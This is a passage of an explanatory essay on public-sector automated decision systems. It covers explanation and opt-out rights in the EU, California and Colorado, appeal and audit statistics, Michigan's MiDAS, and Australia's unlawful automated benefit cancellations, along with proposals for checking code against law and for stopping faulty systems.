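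The court suggested that it may be enough to tell the person the extent to which different data would have changed the result. The agency could tell the waiter that it would not have flagged him if his recorded April income had been 900 euros, which would lead him to the duplicated wages. Such an explanation would be less useful to someone whose data were correct, because it would not show whether the rule itself was lawful.

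A company that claims a trade secret must disclose the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, but the judges ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. Disclosure to an authority or court lets an expert check the formula without publishing it, but the person still depends on that body having the time and skill to check it. CK's dispute had already reached an Austrian court by 2019.

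Like the British safeguards under Article 22C, this right covers only automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also applies when an official makes the decision, as long as the organisation bases it on the output of a high-risk AI system. People can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

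A system like MiDAS, which only followed written rules, would probably fall outside the Act's definition of AI, and so outside Article 86. EU or national law can also create exceptions to the article. The right depends on the Act's high-risk category, whose rules for benefits and policing apply only from December 2027, so it may be of little use before then. Even when it applies, Article 86 gives people an explanation but no new right to have the decision changed.

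### Finding out that a machine was involved

People can ask for an explanation only if they suspect there is something to explain. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) examined the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, using simple searches like those a member of the public might try.

According to OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, published in January 2026, four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on automated decisions, and the four that disclosed their use did not make clear how it worked. One agency said it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight, but did not mention that a program calculated the fees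 in its online portal.

Some of the silent agencies may have had nothing to disclose, since an agency with legal authority to automate decisions may not use it. The OAIC found outside evidence of undisclosed use at only two of them. It has since updated its guidelines to implement the review's recommendations (OAIC's *Icon alert edition 30*). From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must also disclose when a program makes or substantially shapes decisions that significantly affect people, according to Holding Redlich's *Automated decision-making and public reporting* (2026). But few people read a privacy policy before answering a debt notice, and a general statement does not show whether software decided their own case.

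Public algorithm registers, such as those in the Netherlands, contain more detail. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied one Dutch city's register through its entry for a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. The entry covered the tool's data, the laws it applied, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure. Eight people from the city, ombudsman offices and civil society groups then mapped how the system worked in practice. They identified dangers the register alone would not have revealed, including that people might be unable to contest a wrong decision.

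Eight people and one tool are a small basis for general conclusions, but earlier research that de Troya and colleagues review also found that registers had too little detail to be useful or were too technical for most citizens. Rotterdam's auditors could not tell whom their city's register was meant to inform. Registers may still help, because an agency has to review its systems and risks to compile one. They may also suit ombudsmen and campaign groups better than individuals. The waiter mainly needs a clear letter, but an ombudsman who receives ten complaints about duplicated wages can use a register to look up the program behind them.

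### Why few appeals do not prove accuracy

Agencies sometimes treat a low number of appeals as a sign that their decisions are sound. Suppose the housing benefit agency makes 10,000 automated decisions and 1,000 are wrong. If 5 per cent of the people with wrong decisions appeal, and 80 per cent of them win, then:

errors corrected = 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 40

The other 960 mistakes remain. If nobody else appeals, the agency sees 50 appeals and 40 changed decisions. It might conclude that 99.6 per cent of its decisions were right, when the true figure is 90 per cent.

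The agency cannot work out its error rate from the 40 successful appeals unless it knows how many of the people it wronged appealed. The next table uses the same 80 per cent success rate.

| Wronged people who appeal | Wrong decisions behind 40 successful appeals | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 1% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 2% | 2,500 | 25% |

The success rate of appeals is no better a guide on its own. A high rate may come from a system that is wrong most of the time, but it may also come from a few obvious mistakes in an otherwise accurate system, because people with strong evidence are more likely to appeal.

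Michigan is a rare case with figures for people who did not appeal. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7 per cent of the total, and nobody appealed the other 62,784. The later review reversed roughly 44,000 of the unappealed findings. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrong findings.

Michigan Public (2016) reported that, according to the state's auditor general, only 8 per cent of fraud findings survived an appeal, and that many people had never received a notice. Few people appealed, mostly because the notices worked so badly, but the high success rate among those who did should have alarmed the agency.

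### Appeals, group claims and audits

An individual appeal is the best way to correct a mistake that depends on one person's circumstances. The waiter has the payslip, and an audit of the agency's files would not find it. Appeals also take the agency fairly little work, since it examines only the cases that people dispute. But they favour people who understand official letters and have time to argue. They can also fail to fix the cause of the mistakes, as when Michigan's judges cancelled individual findings while MiDAS went on producing new ones.

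A group claim can change the rule. The Idaho case forced the state to repair its formula, and the federal settlement in Michigan led to a review of the cases of tens of thousands of people, most of whom had never appealed. But a group claim needs lawyers and a problem that many people share, and it takes years to resolve. Filing deadlines can exclude most victims, and compensation comes long after a person has lost a home. Group claims are therefore better at ending a faulty practice than at preventing the harm it causes.

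Random audits can find mistakes even when nobody complains. The housing benefit agency could draw 400 of its 10,000 decisions at random and have experienced caseworkers investigate each one afresh, contacting the recipient and the employer. If 40 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10 per cent, with a margin of about 3 percentage points. The agency would estimate that it had made between 700 and 1,300 mistakes in all, although appeals had corrected only 40.

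An audit corrects only the sampled cases unless the agency applies the findings to the rest. If 15 of the 40 errors came from duplicated wage reports, the agency could search all 10,000 records for duplicates, cancel the resulting debts without waiting for appeals and fix the program. Rare errors might not appear in the sample, so people would still need a way to appeal.

The auditors also have to assess the agency's reading of the law independently. Caseworkers who accepted that wages could be averaged over a quarter would have confirmed many of Michigan's false findings, even if they checked the arithmetic carefully. An audit should therefore include a lawyer who compares the rule in the program with the statute. The agency should publish the results so that claimants and their lawyers can dispute them.

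## Opting out of automated processing

An appeal can help the waiter only after the agency has accused him. An opt-out is a person's right to refuse automated processing and be dealt with another way, and it might have kept his file away from the software. The term covers four arrangements, and a person may have one without the others.

| Arrangement | Example | Does it bind governments? |
|---|---|---|
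| Refusing data collection | Declining a face scan at a US airport | Yes, but many foreign travellers cannot refuse |
| Objecting to profiling | Article 21 of the GDPR | Yes, with wide exceptions |
| Choosing a human decision at the start | California's rules, from January 2027 | Generally no |
| Asking for a human after the event | Colorado's Act, from January 2027 | Unclear |

The waiter could not have refused the collection of his wage data, because his employer reports his wages. If he had successfully objected to profiling, he would not have been flagged. An official deciding his case from the start would have had the same duplicated wage data as the software, and might or might not have noticed the duplication.

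### The right to object in Europe

Article 21 lets people object to the use of their data, including for profiling, for reasons specific to their situation. It applies when an organisation's legal basis for using the data is a task in the public interest or its own legitimate interests. The organisation must stop using the data if someone objects, unless it shows compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests or needs the data for a legal claim. These exceptions do not apply to objections to direct marketing.

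Suppose a woman has moved four times in two years to escape a violent partner, and the housing benefit agency's fraud model factors in how many addresses a person has had. She can object to the profiling and ask the agency to suspend it while it considers her reasons. The agency may answer that it has to find fraud, but it would also need to explain why an official could not check her file instead. A recipient who simply dislikes profiling has a much weaker case.

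The right to object has large gaps when governments process the data. It does not apply if a statute requires the processing, so a parliament that changes "may score recipients" to "must score recipients" removes the right without mentioning it. National law can also restrict it for purposes such as taxation, social security and public security. Police work on crime falls under a separate EU directive that contains no such right.

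### California and Colorado

California's rules on automated decision-making technology come closest to letting people choose at the start whether software decides about them. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) explains that the rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business must either let people opt out of the software or let them appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the result. A company that expects few appeals will probably prefer to offer appeals rather than an opt-out.

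Businesses also need not offer an opt-out for a tool that only assesses how well applicants would perform in a job or on a course, if the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. The rules apply only where software decides without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business that involves such a person in every decision need not offer an opt-out, though its customers may be better off with human review than with an opt-out few of them would use.

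California's privacy law generally does not apply to government agencies, according to a fact sheet from the California Privacy Protection Agency, so its opt-out rights do little for people dealing with the government. The rules also do not cover decisions about public benefits.

Since July 2023, Colorado's general privacy law has let consumers opt out of profiling that a business uses for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts data that state and local governments use for noncommercial purposes, so it does little for benefit recipients. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a newer law on automated decisions signed in May 2026, adds no opt-out. It replaced a 2024 AI law that never came into operation, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Organisations must tell people when software materially influences an important decision, and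 must explain its role within 30 days if the result is unfavourable. People can then correct wrong data, but not a score or prediction, and can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and not default to the software's output.

The Act is ambiguous about whether it binds government agencies. It covers decisions on public benefits, but it places the duties on "a person doing business in Colorado", and its standard of what is commercially reasonable is hard to apply to an agency that sells nothing. In *SB 26-189*, an analysis of the introduced bill written for the legislature, Armstrong and Vivek (2026) expected that state officials might have extra work ensuring that agencies complied. A private contractor that decides benefit claims would more clearly be bound. But the Act excludes activities related to fraud-prevention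 technology, so even a contractor might not have to give the waiter a review of his flag.

Enforcement may also start slowly. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's duties. Before the final rules were published, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a grace period of at least twelve months after their publication. The attorney general's office had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Armstrong and Vivek also report that in April 2026, in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, a federal court barred enforcement of the 2024 law, and of any law amending it, until the attorney general had finished the rules and the court had ruled.

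### Face scans at American airports

Two federal agencies scan faces at US airports. At security checkpoints, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) compares a live photo with the passenger's identity document. The TSA introduced the scans as voluntary for everyone. A passenger who declines shows the document to an officer instead and should not lose their place in the queue. At the border, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) compares travellers with passport and visa photos that the government already holds. US citizens may ask an officer to inspect their passport by hand instead. Foreign nationals generally do not have this choice, because a rule in force since 26 December 2025 lets CBP require a photo from them when they enter or leave the country.

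Passengers learn about the choice mainly from signs. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some of CBP's signs were missing or obscured and that the signs gave little information on how to refuse. At Las Vegas airport, one sign said CBP would keep US citizens' photos for up to 14 days, and another gave the correct figure of 12 hours.

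The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, collected passengers' accounts of TSA scans for a 2025 report, *Comply to Fly?*. Most said officers had not told them they could refuse, and some passengers who refused met with hostility. People with a complaint were probably more likely to send in an account, so the report is better evidence that these problems occur than of how common they are.

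Few passengers seem to refuse. In 2018 Delta Air Lines said that under 2 per cent did so at its international terminal in Atlanta. Some of the rest surely liked the faster boarding, but others may have missed the sign or worried about missing a flight. TSA could find out how much the signs matter by having officers in randomly chosen lanes ask each passenger, "Photo or ID?" If far more people refused in those lanes, the low refusal rate elsewhere would be weak evidence of consent.

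A passenger who successfully refuses avoids only a new photo, and the old ones stay in government databases. The choice at checkpoints also depends on TSA's own policy, which the agency could change without a vote in Congress.

### Why enforcement rarely allows a refusal

A passenger who refuses a face scan still has to prove who they are, but in most enforcement, refusing the software would mean avoiding the check. Drivers who intended to speed would be the most likely to opt out of speed cameras, and no officer would be there to measure their speed another way. According to an internal government document that 404 Media published in 2025, people cannot decline a scan by the face recognition app that US immigration officers use on the street. A 2024 draft of California's rules likewise let businesses refuse some opt-outs for reasons of security or fraud prevention.

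Suppose the housing benefit agency lets recipients opt out of its fraud model, and 40 per cent of the 1,000 fraudsters do so, compared with 2 per cent of the 99,000 honest recipients.

| | Opted out | Stayed in |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 400 | 600 |
| Honest recipients | 1,980 | 97,020 |
| Share who commit fraud | 16.8% | 0.6% |

At the medium threshold, 13.9 per cent of the model's flags were correct before anyone could opt out. Of those who refused, 17 per cent were fraudsters, so refusing would be slightly better evidence of fraud than a flag. Investigators would be tempted to treat it as such, although the other 83 per cent were honest. The model would also work less well for everyone else. It would flag 480 fraudsters and 4,851 honest people, so only 9 per cent of its flags would be correct.

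The agency could have an official examine the file of everyone who opts out. At 20 minutes each, the 2,380 files would take about 793 hours. Fraudsters would gain little by opting out, but every honest person who did so would be checked, whereas the model flags only 5 per cent of honest recipients. If the agency instead checked people who opted out at random, at the same rate at which the model used to flag people, it would open about 137 files and find only about 23 of the 400 fraudsters. It therefore has to choose between burdening honest people who opt out and letting most fraudsters avoid detection by opting out.

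Much of this problem can be avoided if people can ask for a human decision after the software flags them and before any penalty is imposed. The software still selects cases, so nobody can escape being flagged by opting out, but anyone who wants to explain themselves to an official can do so before losing money.

A non-digital channel helps people who cannot use a website or an app. In June 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the government could make online applications for residence permits compulsory only if it helped people who had difficulty with them and, as a last resort, offered another way to apply. But such a channel may not change who decides, since a clerk can type a paper form into the same system.

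Legislators can also limit data collection for everyone, which requires no action from the people affected. In 2026, Colorado's legislature considered three bills to restrict police access to potentially identifying data. One would have barred government bodies from accessing historical location data collected by number plate readers. The legislature postponed all three bills indefinitely, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*.

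### What it costs to refuse

Most people keep the default, so it largely determines how many people an opt-out protects. Those who do opt out have to understand what they are refusing. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Australia's privacy regulator has cautioned against relying too much on notice and consent, because this leaves individuals to work out the risks of complicated data practices. Amsterdam's own specialists took years to understand a fraud model, so a tenant applying for help with the rent can hardly be expected to assess it.

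Delay can make the choice to opt out useless. If software approves a housing benefit claim in a day and an official takes six weeks, a tenant who owes rent on Friday will choose the software. California requires businesses to state that they will not retaliate against people who opt out and to describe how they will decide those people's cases. But a slow queue may not count as retaliation, even if it deters as many people as retaliation would. An agency that wants to offer a real choice would need enough officials to decide claims about as quickly as the software does.

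An opt-out also leaves the system's goals, including its target and threshold, unchanged. In the fraud example, it spares only 99 honest people a false flag, and 4,851 still receive one. The agency may also feel less pressure to change the system. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that an organisation can get worse when its most demanding customers leave, because it loses the people most likely to complain. Recipients who understand the model well enough to refuse it are probably also the ones who would have challenged it.

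Ji (2026) makes a related philosophical argument in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that people can have plenty of options without any influence over how a system defines need, merit or risk. Remedies for individuals usually begin after those definitions are fixed. Ji is mainly concerned with choices that shape a life, such as a career, but the point also holds for benefits. A recipient can choose who applies the agency's definition of a suspicious claim and still have no say in that definition.

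### Whether people need a human decision

People ask for a human to decide because they expect a better or more respectful decision. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that this expectation justifies a general right. The argument concerns decisions that officials make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare and bail. It does not cover many of the matters that courts now settle at trial.

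Huq considers four possible justifications for a right to a human decision. Human decisions might be more accurate. People might have an interest in taking part and giving their reasons. The state might owe each person an individual, reasoned decision. Machine decisions might also harm society more widely. Huq finds that none of these supports a general right, and adds that the contrast between human and machine is less sharp than it looks, because people design and train the machine and the dispute is therefore about when they take part.

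Insisting on human judgment can do harm. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to pressure from residents and stopped using a model that was very good at locating defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found such pipes much less often. Huq also gives weight to a case in favor of human review, in which Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. No one caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result.

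Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. Calibration normally means that predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives a group of people a 20 per cent risk of fraud, about 20 per cent of them should turn out to have committed it. Calibration cannot be enough by itself. If 1 per cent of housing benefit recipients committed fraud, a program that gave every recipient a risk of 1 per cent would be perfectly calibrated but useless. A model can also be well calibrated to a bad target, such as past investigators' mistaken findings. A court would therefore also have to examine the target and the errors, much as the federal judge did in the Idaho Medicaid case.

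Huq's later essay in *Psyche*, "What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong", extends the argument to appeals. If mainly wealthy parents challenge low grades that their children deserved, and human reviewers give in, appeals will increase the number of wrong grades. Huq therefore wants review to focus on how the whole tool performs. The danger is real where an appeal depends on persuasion, but it is much smaller for the waiter, whose payslip is enough to decide his case. A review of the whole tool might also come too late to save his home.

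The evidence on accuracy partly supports Huq. Most of the bail judges described earlier did worse than the algorithm they overruled. But the Colorado child protection teams appear to have done better with a score than the score would have done alone, so a choice between human and machine can leave out the best option, which is a human using the machine's score.

The dignity-based reply is that people are owed more than accuracy. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They add that automated decisions tend to rely on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. An official who hears why a recipient missed the deadline can recognise grief or shame as a reason, but a program can act only on what somebody has recorded.

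Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a different reason in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), arguing that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to being judged in turn. Unlike software, an official who refuses a hardship waiver could one day need one. Their objection to automated judgment applies however accurate the software is.

These arguments matter much more for deciding on the hardship waiver than for checking when a form arrived. They also depend on the official listening, and an applicant gets little more recognition from a reviewer with five minutes for each file than from a program.

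Not everyone wants a human to decide their case. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay that builds on Huq's article, suggests that the public may in time stop preferring human decisions and demand decisions by AI. Some people already have reason to prefer a machine. The Dutch girl who received a smaller grant because she could sew her own clothes would have done better with a program that did not use that information.

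## Keeping a system within the law, and stopping it

A program that applies the law correctly at first can break it years later if parliament changes the law and nobody updates the code. This happened to an Australian system that penalises people on unemployment benefits. Officials took 17 months to learn of the fault and almost ten more to stop it.

### Demerits and penalties

Australians on unemployment benefits have to meet "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since July 2018, a largely automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised people who repeatedly fail to meet them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, Services Australia pays the benefits, and contracted employment service providers deal with most jobseekers.

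The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation by the official who oversees federal agencies, explains how the penalties build up. A jobseeker who misses an obligation without a valid reason receives a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements. Anyone it finds capable enters the "Penalty Zone", where the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again.

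### "Must" becomes "may"

Until 8 April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act required officials to impose the penalty if a jobseeker had persistently failed and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the section, so an officer also had to decide whether the penalty was an appropriate response. For example, a jobseeker who missed a morning appointment without a good excuse but turned up that afternoon might keep the payment.

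Nobody changed the software, so it cancelled the payment as soon as an officer recorded a third failure without a reasonable excuse. The officers did not consider the new question either.

Services Australia had nearly noticed the problem a year earlier. In April 2021 its staff asked what removing "must" would mean, and said it was "critically important" to meet the department about this and other points. The department replied that the bill would support existing processes without changing them, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Within the department, policy staff assumed that the lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers assumed that policy staff understood the amendment.

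The department's belief had some basis, since the bill's explanatory memorandum also reflected an intention to leave processes unchanged. But the memorandum said officials could spare people for whom a penalty was "not the appropriate response". In any case, officials must apply the law as parliament enacts it, and its wording gave them that choice.

### From the first warning to repayment

| Date | Event |
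|---|---|
| September 2023 | External lawyers working on another issue alert the department |
| March 2024 | The department receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | The department's secretary, its top official, pauses these cancellations without a public announcement |
| 27 November 2024 | The department briefs the Ombudsman's office |
| 26 February 2025 | The secretary gives a Senate committee the number of people affected |
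| 5 June 2025 | The department starts contacting them |
| 1 December 2025 | 604 people have received a total of A$872,964 |

The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have paused cancellations in September 2023, but found that the department knew enough to act by March 2024. The system made 985 unlawful cancellations in about 27 months, roughly 36 a month. If they were evenly spread, more than 100 came after the draft advice. With so few cases a month, officers could have decided each one by hand while the lawyers finished their work.

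The 985 cancellations affected 964 people, because some lost their payment more than once. Information Age gives a total of 1,009 people by adding 45 who lost payments under section 42AM, which covers jobseekers who do not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks of a notice to do so. The system cancelled those 45 people's payments after the July pause, and the secretary did not pause this provision until 24 September 2024.

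Neither figure is the full total. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report on the scheme, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), notes wider concerns about section 42AM and cites a Guardian article reporting more than 300,000 illegal cancellations. In October 2026 the government invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026).

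### Restarting before the safeguards were ready

The 2022 Act also required the department's secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, binding rules on matters such as natural justice, bias and privacy, but it set no deadline. The department drafted one, then delayed it after the Robodebt royal commission to wait for a government-wide policy. The Ombudsman objected that the department could have adopted the rules and revised them later. Public consultation on a new draft closed on 28 September 2026, according to DEWR (2026), and the department is still considering the responses.

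Meanwhile the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the software and concluded in June 2025 that it was increasingly unstable, that its logic did not match the law, and that nobody could vouch for its decisions.

The department accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations, and the government announced A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers (The Point, 2026). In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026), the department's secretary, promised to resume each penalty only once the processes and software behind it complied with the law.

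On 26 October 2026 the department resumed cancellations under section 42AM and suspensions for refusing work. DEWR expects the other measures, including penalties under section 42AF(2), to follow in early 2027. The Antipoverty Centre and other groups objected in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) that the department had not shown how it had dealt with unlawful decisions. They noted that the department had cancelled more than 80,000 payments in a single year under the returning rules.

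The department has tested and mapped its processes, so the system may well be safer now. But some automated penalties had never stopped, and the others resumed before the protections that parliament had ordered more than four years earlier were in place. In August 2025, ACOSS, the peak body for Australian welfare groups, pointed out that the system was still suspending hundreds of thousands of people's payments each quarter.

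### Matching the law to the code

An agency can catch this kind of fault with a table that links each part of a provision to the code or person that applies it. A simple version for section 42AF(2) might look like this.

| Legal condition | Who decides under the 2022 law | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent failures | An official, following a legal instrument | The system tracked the person's record |
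| No reasonable excuse | An officer | An officer investigated and recorded a finding |
| The penalty is appropriate ("may") | An officer | Nobody decided, and the system cancelled the payment |

For each row, a working version would also list the code's location, its version number and the test cases. When a bill changes a provision, staff can then look up the affected rows and write test cases whose outcomes differ under the old and new law, such as the jobseeker who arrives in the afternoon. If the software cannot produce the outcome that the new law allows, it should not apply the provision after the law takes effect.

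A named official should also be in charge of the table and sign off every row before a new law or software version takes effect. Under Australian social security law, a computer's decision counts as the secretary's own, so the scheme already had someone legally responsible, but nobody had the job of checking that the software still matched the statute. The two agencies have since agreed a protocol on who does what when legislation changes. However, a protocol between organisations can still leave each waiting for the other.

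Software updates need the same check. The department found two faults, one in April 2020 and another in 2021, that kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. Together they affected 1,165 people. The department released fixes in August and September 2023, but these caused a third fault, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. Before releasing an update, an agency can run several months of past cases through the old and new versions and ask the owner to explain every difference in the results.

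This is possible only if the agency logs the facts available at the time, the version of the rules and code, each person's decision with reasons, and the notice sent. The department's records were not good enough to settle compensation for 361 of the 964 people. It asked those 361 people for more information about events up to three years earlier, and only 54 supplied any. Even with perfect logs, the department could not have known what officers would have decided about a question they never considered.

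### Signs that a system has drifted

An override rate near zero is a warning sign, but an agency has to measure the rate separately for each legal condition, because the overall rate can be high even when the rate for one condition is zero. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia rejected 27 per cent of the 18,170 Penalty Zone failures it investigated. Most rejections concerned matters such as illness or confusion about an appointment, which bear on whether the person had failed or had an excuse. Officers never spared a person after finding no excuse, because the process had no step for doing so.

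A jump in penalties after a software update is another sign. Random counts usually vary by about the square root of their average, so an agency might investigate any week in which:

penalties > average + 3 × √average

In 2023–24, 6,895 jobseekers received financial penalties, or about 133 a week. The alarm would therefore sound above about 168 a week. It would catch an update that doubled the number of penalties, but not the third software fault. That fault's 99 wrong penalties added only four or five a week, if they were spread evenly over the roughly five months before the department found it. The reason to rerun old cases before an update is to catch small faults like this one.

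Staff can use complaints to find a bad rule if they record which rule each complaint concerns. The department and Services Australia received 11,652 complaints over two years, and the department could sort them by reason and provider, which helps to identify a bad provider. But a fault in the central software affects the customers of every provider, so there may be only a few complaints about it at each one. The department also could not report the outcomes of complaints about providers or how many provider decisions jobseekers had challenged.

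It is a warning sign when an agency loses appeals and the code stays the same, as happened in Michigan. Each time an agency loses an appeal, someone should record whether it got a fact wrong or applied a wrong rule. If the rule was wrong, the owner should correct the program and search for everyone else it affected. In Australia, jobseekers could not appeal against the demerits that led to the Penalty Zone, and the Ombudsman could not establish how the department used the figures on overturned decisions.

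### When to switch off, and how to repay

Officials deciding during a crisis whether to stop a system have reasons to wait for one more piece of advice. An agency can avoid this delay by setting the conditions for stopping the system in advance. The deadlines and figures below are only examples.

| What the agency learns | What it does |
|---|---|
| Written legal advice that a type of penalty is probably unlawful | Officers take over these decisions within two working days, or the agency pauses them |
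| An update changes the results of old cases and nobody can explain why | The agency goes back to the previous version |
| More than 2 per cent of a random sample of penalties are wrong | The agency pauses new penalties until it has found the cause |

The first condition would have required the department to act by March 2024. One objection is that a weak legal argument could then halt a lawful scheme. Having officers make the decisions instead largely answers this, because enforcement can continue. Even 80,000 cancellations a year, at 20 minutes each, would occupy only about 20 full-time officers, although speaking to every jobseeker would take longer. A pause also does less harm than the fault, because letting some people escape a penalty they deserved is less serious than leaving a wrongly penalised person without income for four weeks.

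The shutdown has to cover more than the faulty code. In February 2025, seven months after the pause, Services Australia was still warning a jobseeker that another failure could lead to cancellation. The department did not update its guidelines for providers until June. A shutdown plan should therefore list related provisions, standard letters and staff instructions. It should also require the agency to preserve its records and notify the public and the ombudsman.

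Repayment was slow as well. The department compensated people only if it concluded that they would have kept their payment had an officer exercised the discretion properly. It recommended payments for 651 of the 964. The Ombudsman found this approach unfair because all the cancellations were unlawful and the department expected vulnerable people to find old evidence of its mistake. People with further losses, such as the cost of a loan, had to make a separate claim, and nobody had done so by December 2025.

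For the larger group, the department is inviting people to claim. It has a reason not to pay everyone automatically, since some had found work and no longer qualified for the benefit. But only 15 per cent of those it asked for information in the first round replied. Where its own records show that someone lost money they were entitled to, it could pay the basic amount straight away and invite claims only for additional losses.

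### Who can force a stop

| Route | Case | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | Targeted Compliance Framework | Six months from announcing the investigation to the first report | Recommendations |
| Auditor | Deloitte's review of the same system | Finished two months before the Ombudsman's first report | Advice to the agency |
| Court | Income apportionment in Australia | Ruling more than four years after the practice ended | Binding ruling |
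| Expiry date | French camera software | On the date in the statute | Ends the legal authority |

The Ombudsman could examine emails and internal assumptions that no jobseeker would have seen, and it published its findings. But the department had already paused section 42AF(2) cancellations, and the Ombudsman could only recommend that the pause continue. Deloitte was able to test the software against the department's rules, which judges rarely do, but an auditor working for an agency depends on that agency to act on the results.

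Courts have the most power over a system that is already running, but they act only when somebody sues. Australia's welfare agency used a method called income apportionment when it did not know in which fortnight a person had earned their wages. The agency stopped using it in December 2020 (TasCOSS's *Australian Government*), but the Federal Court did not rule it invalid until July 2025. The government then agreed to waive debts going back to 2003 and pay compensation of up to A$600 (The Nightly's *Millions of Australians to receive compensation over unlawful Centrelink debt calculation*). The Dutch court ruled against SyRI while the law was still in force, but six years after the system gained its legal basis.

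An expiry date can stop a system without a complaint or a lawsuit. A French law of 2023 let the authorities use software to detect events such as crowd surges in camera footage around the Paris Olympics, but only until 31 March 2025. Parliament voted to extend the trial, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it had too little to do with the rest of the bill. The authorities then needed a new law to continue. However, an expiry date comes too late for a fault discovered in the first month, and legislators may renew a programme without examining it.

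An expiry date in the 2022 Australian Act could have enforced the Act's safeguards. If the power to automate penalties had lapsed after a year unless the Digital Protections Framework was in force, the department would have lost its system by delaying. Without that deadline, it could delay the framework and keep cancelling payments. Such a clause should cover only penalties, so that a missed deadline never stops the benefits themselves.
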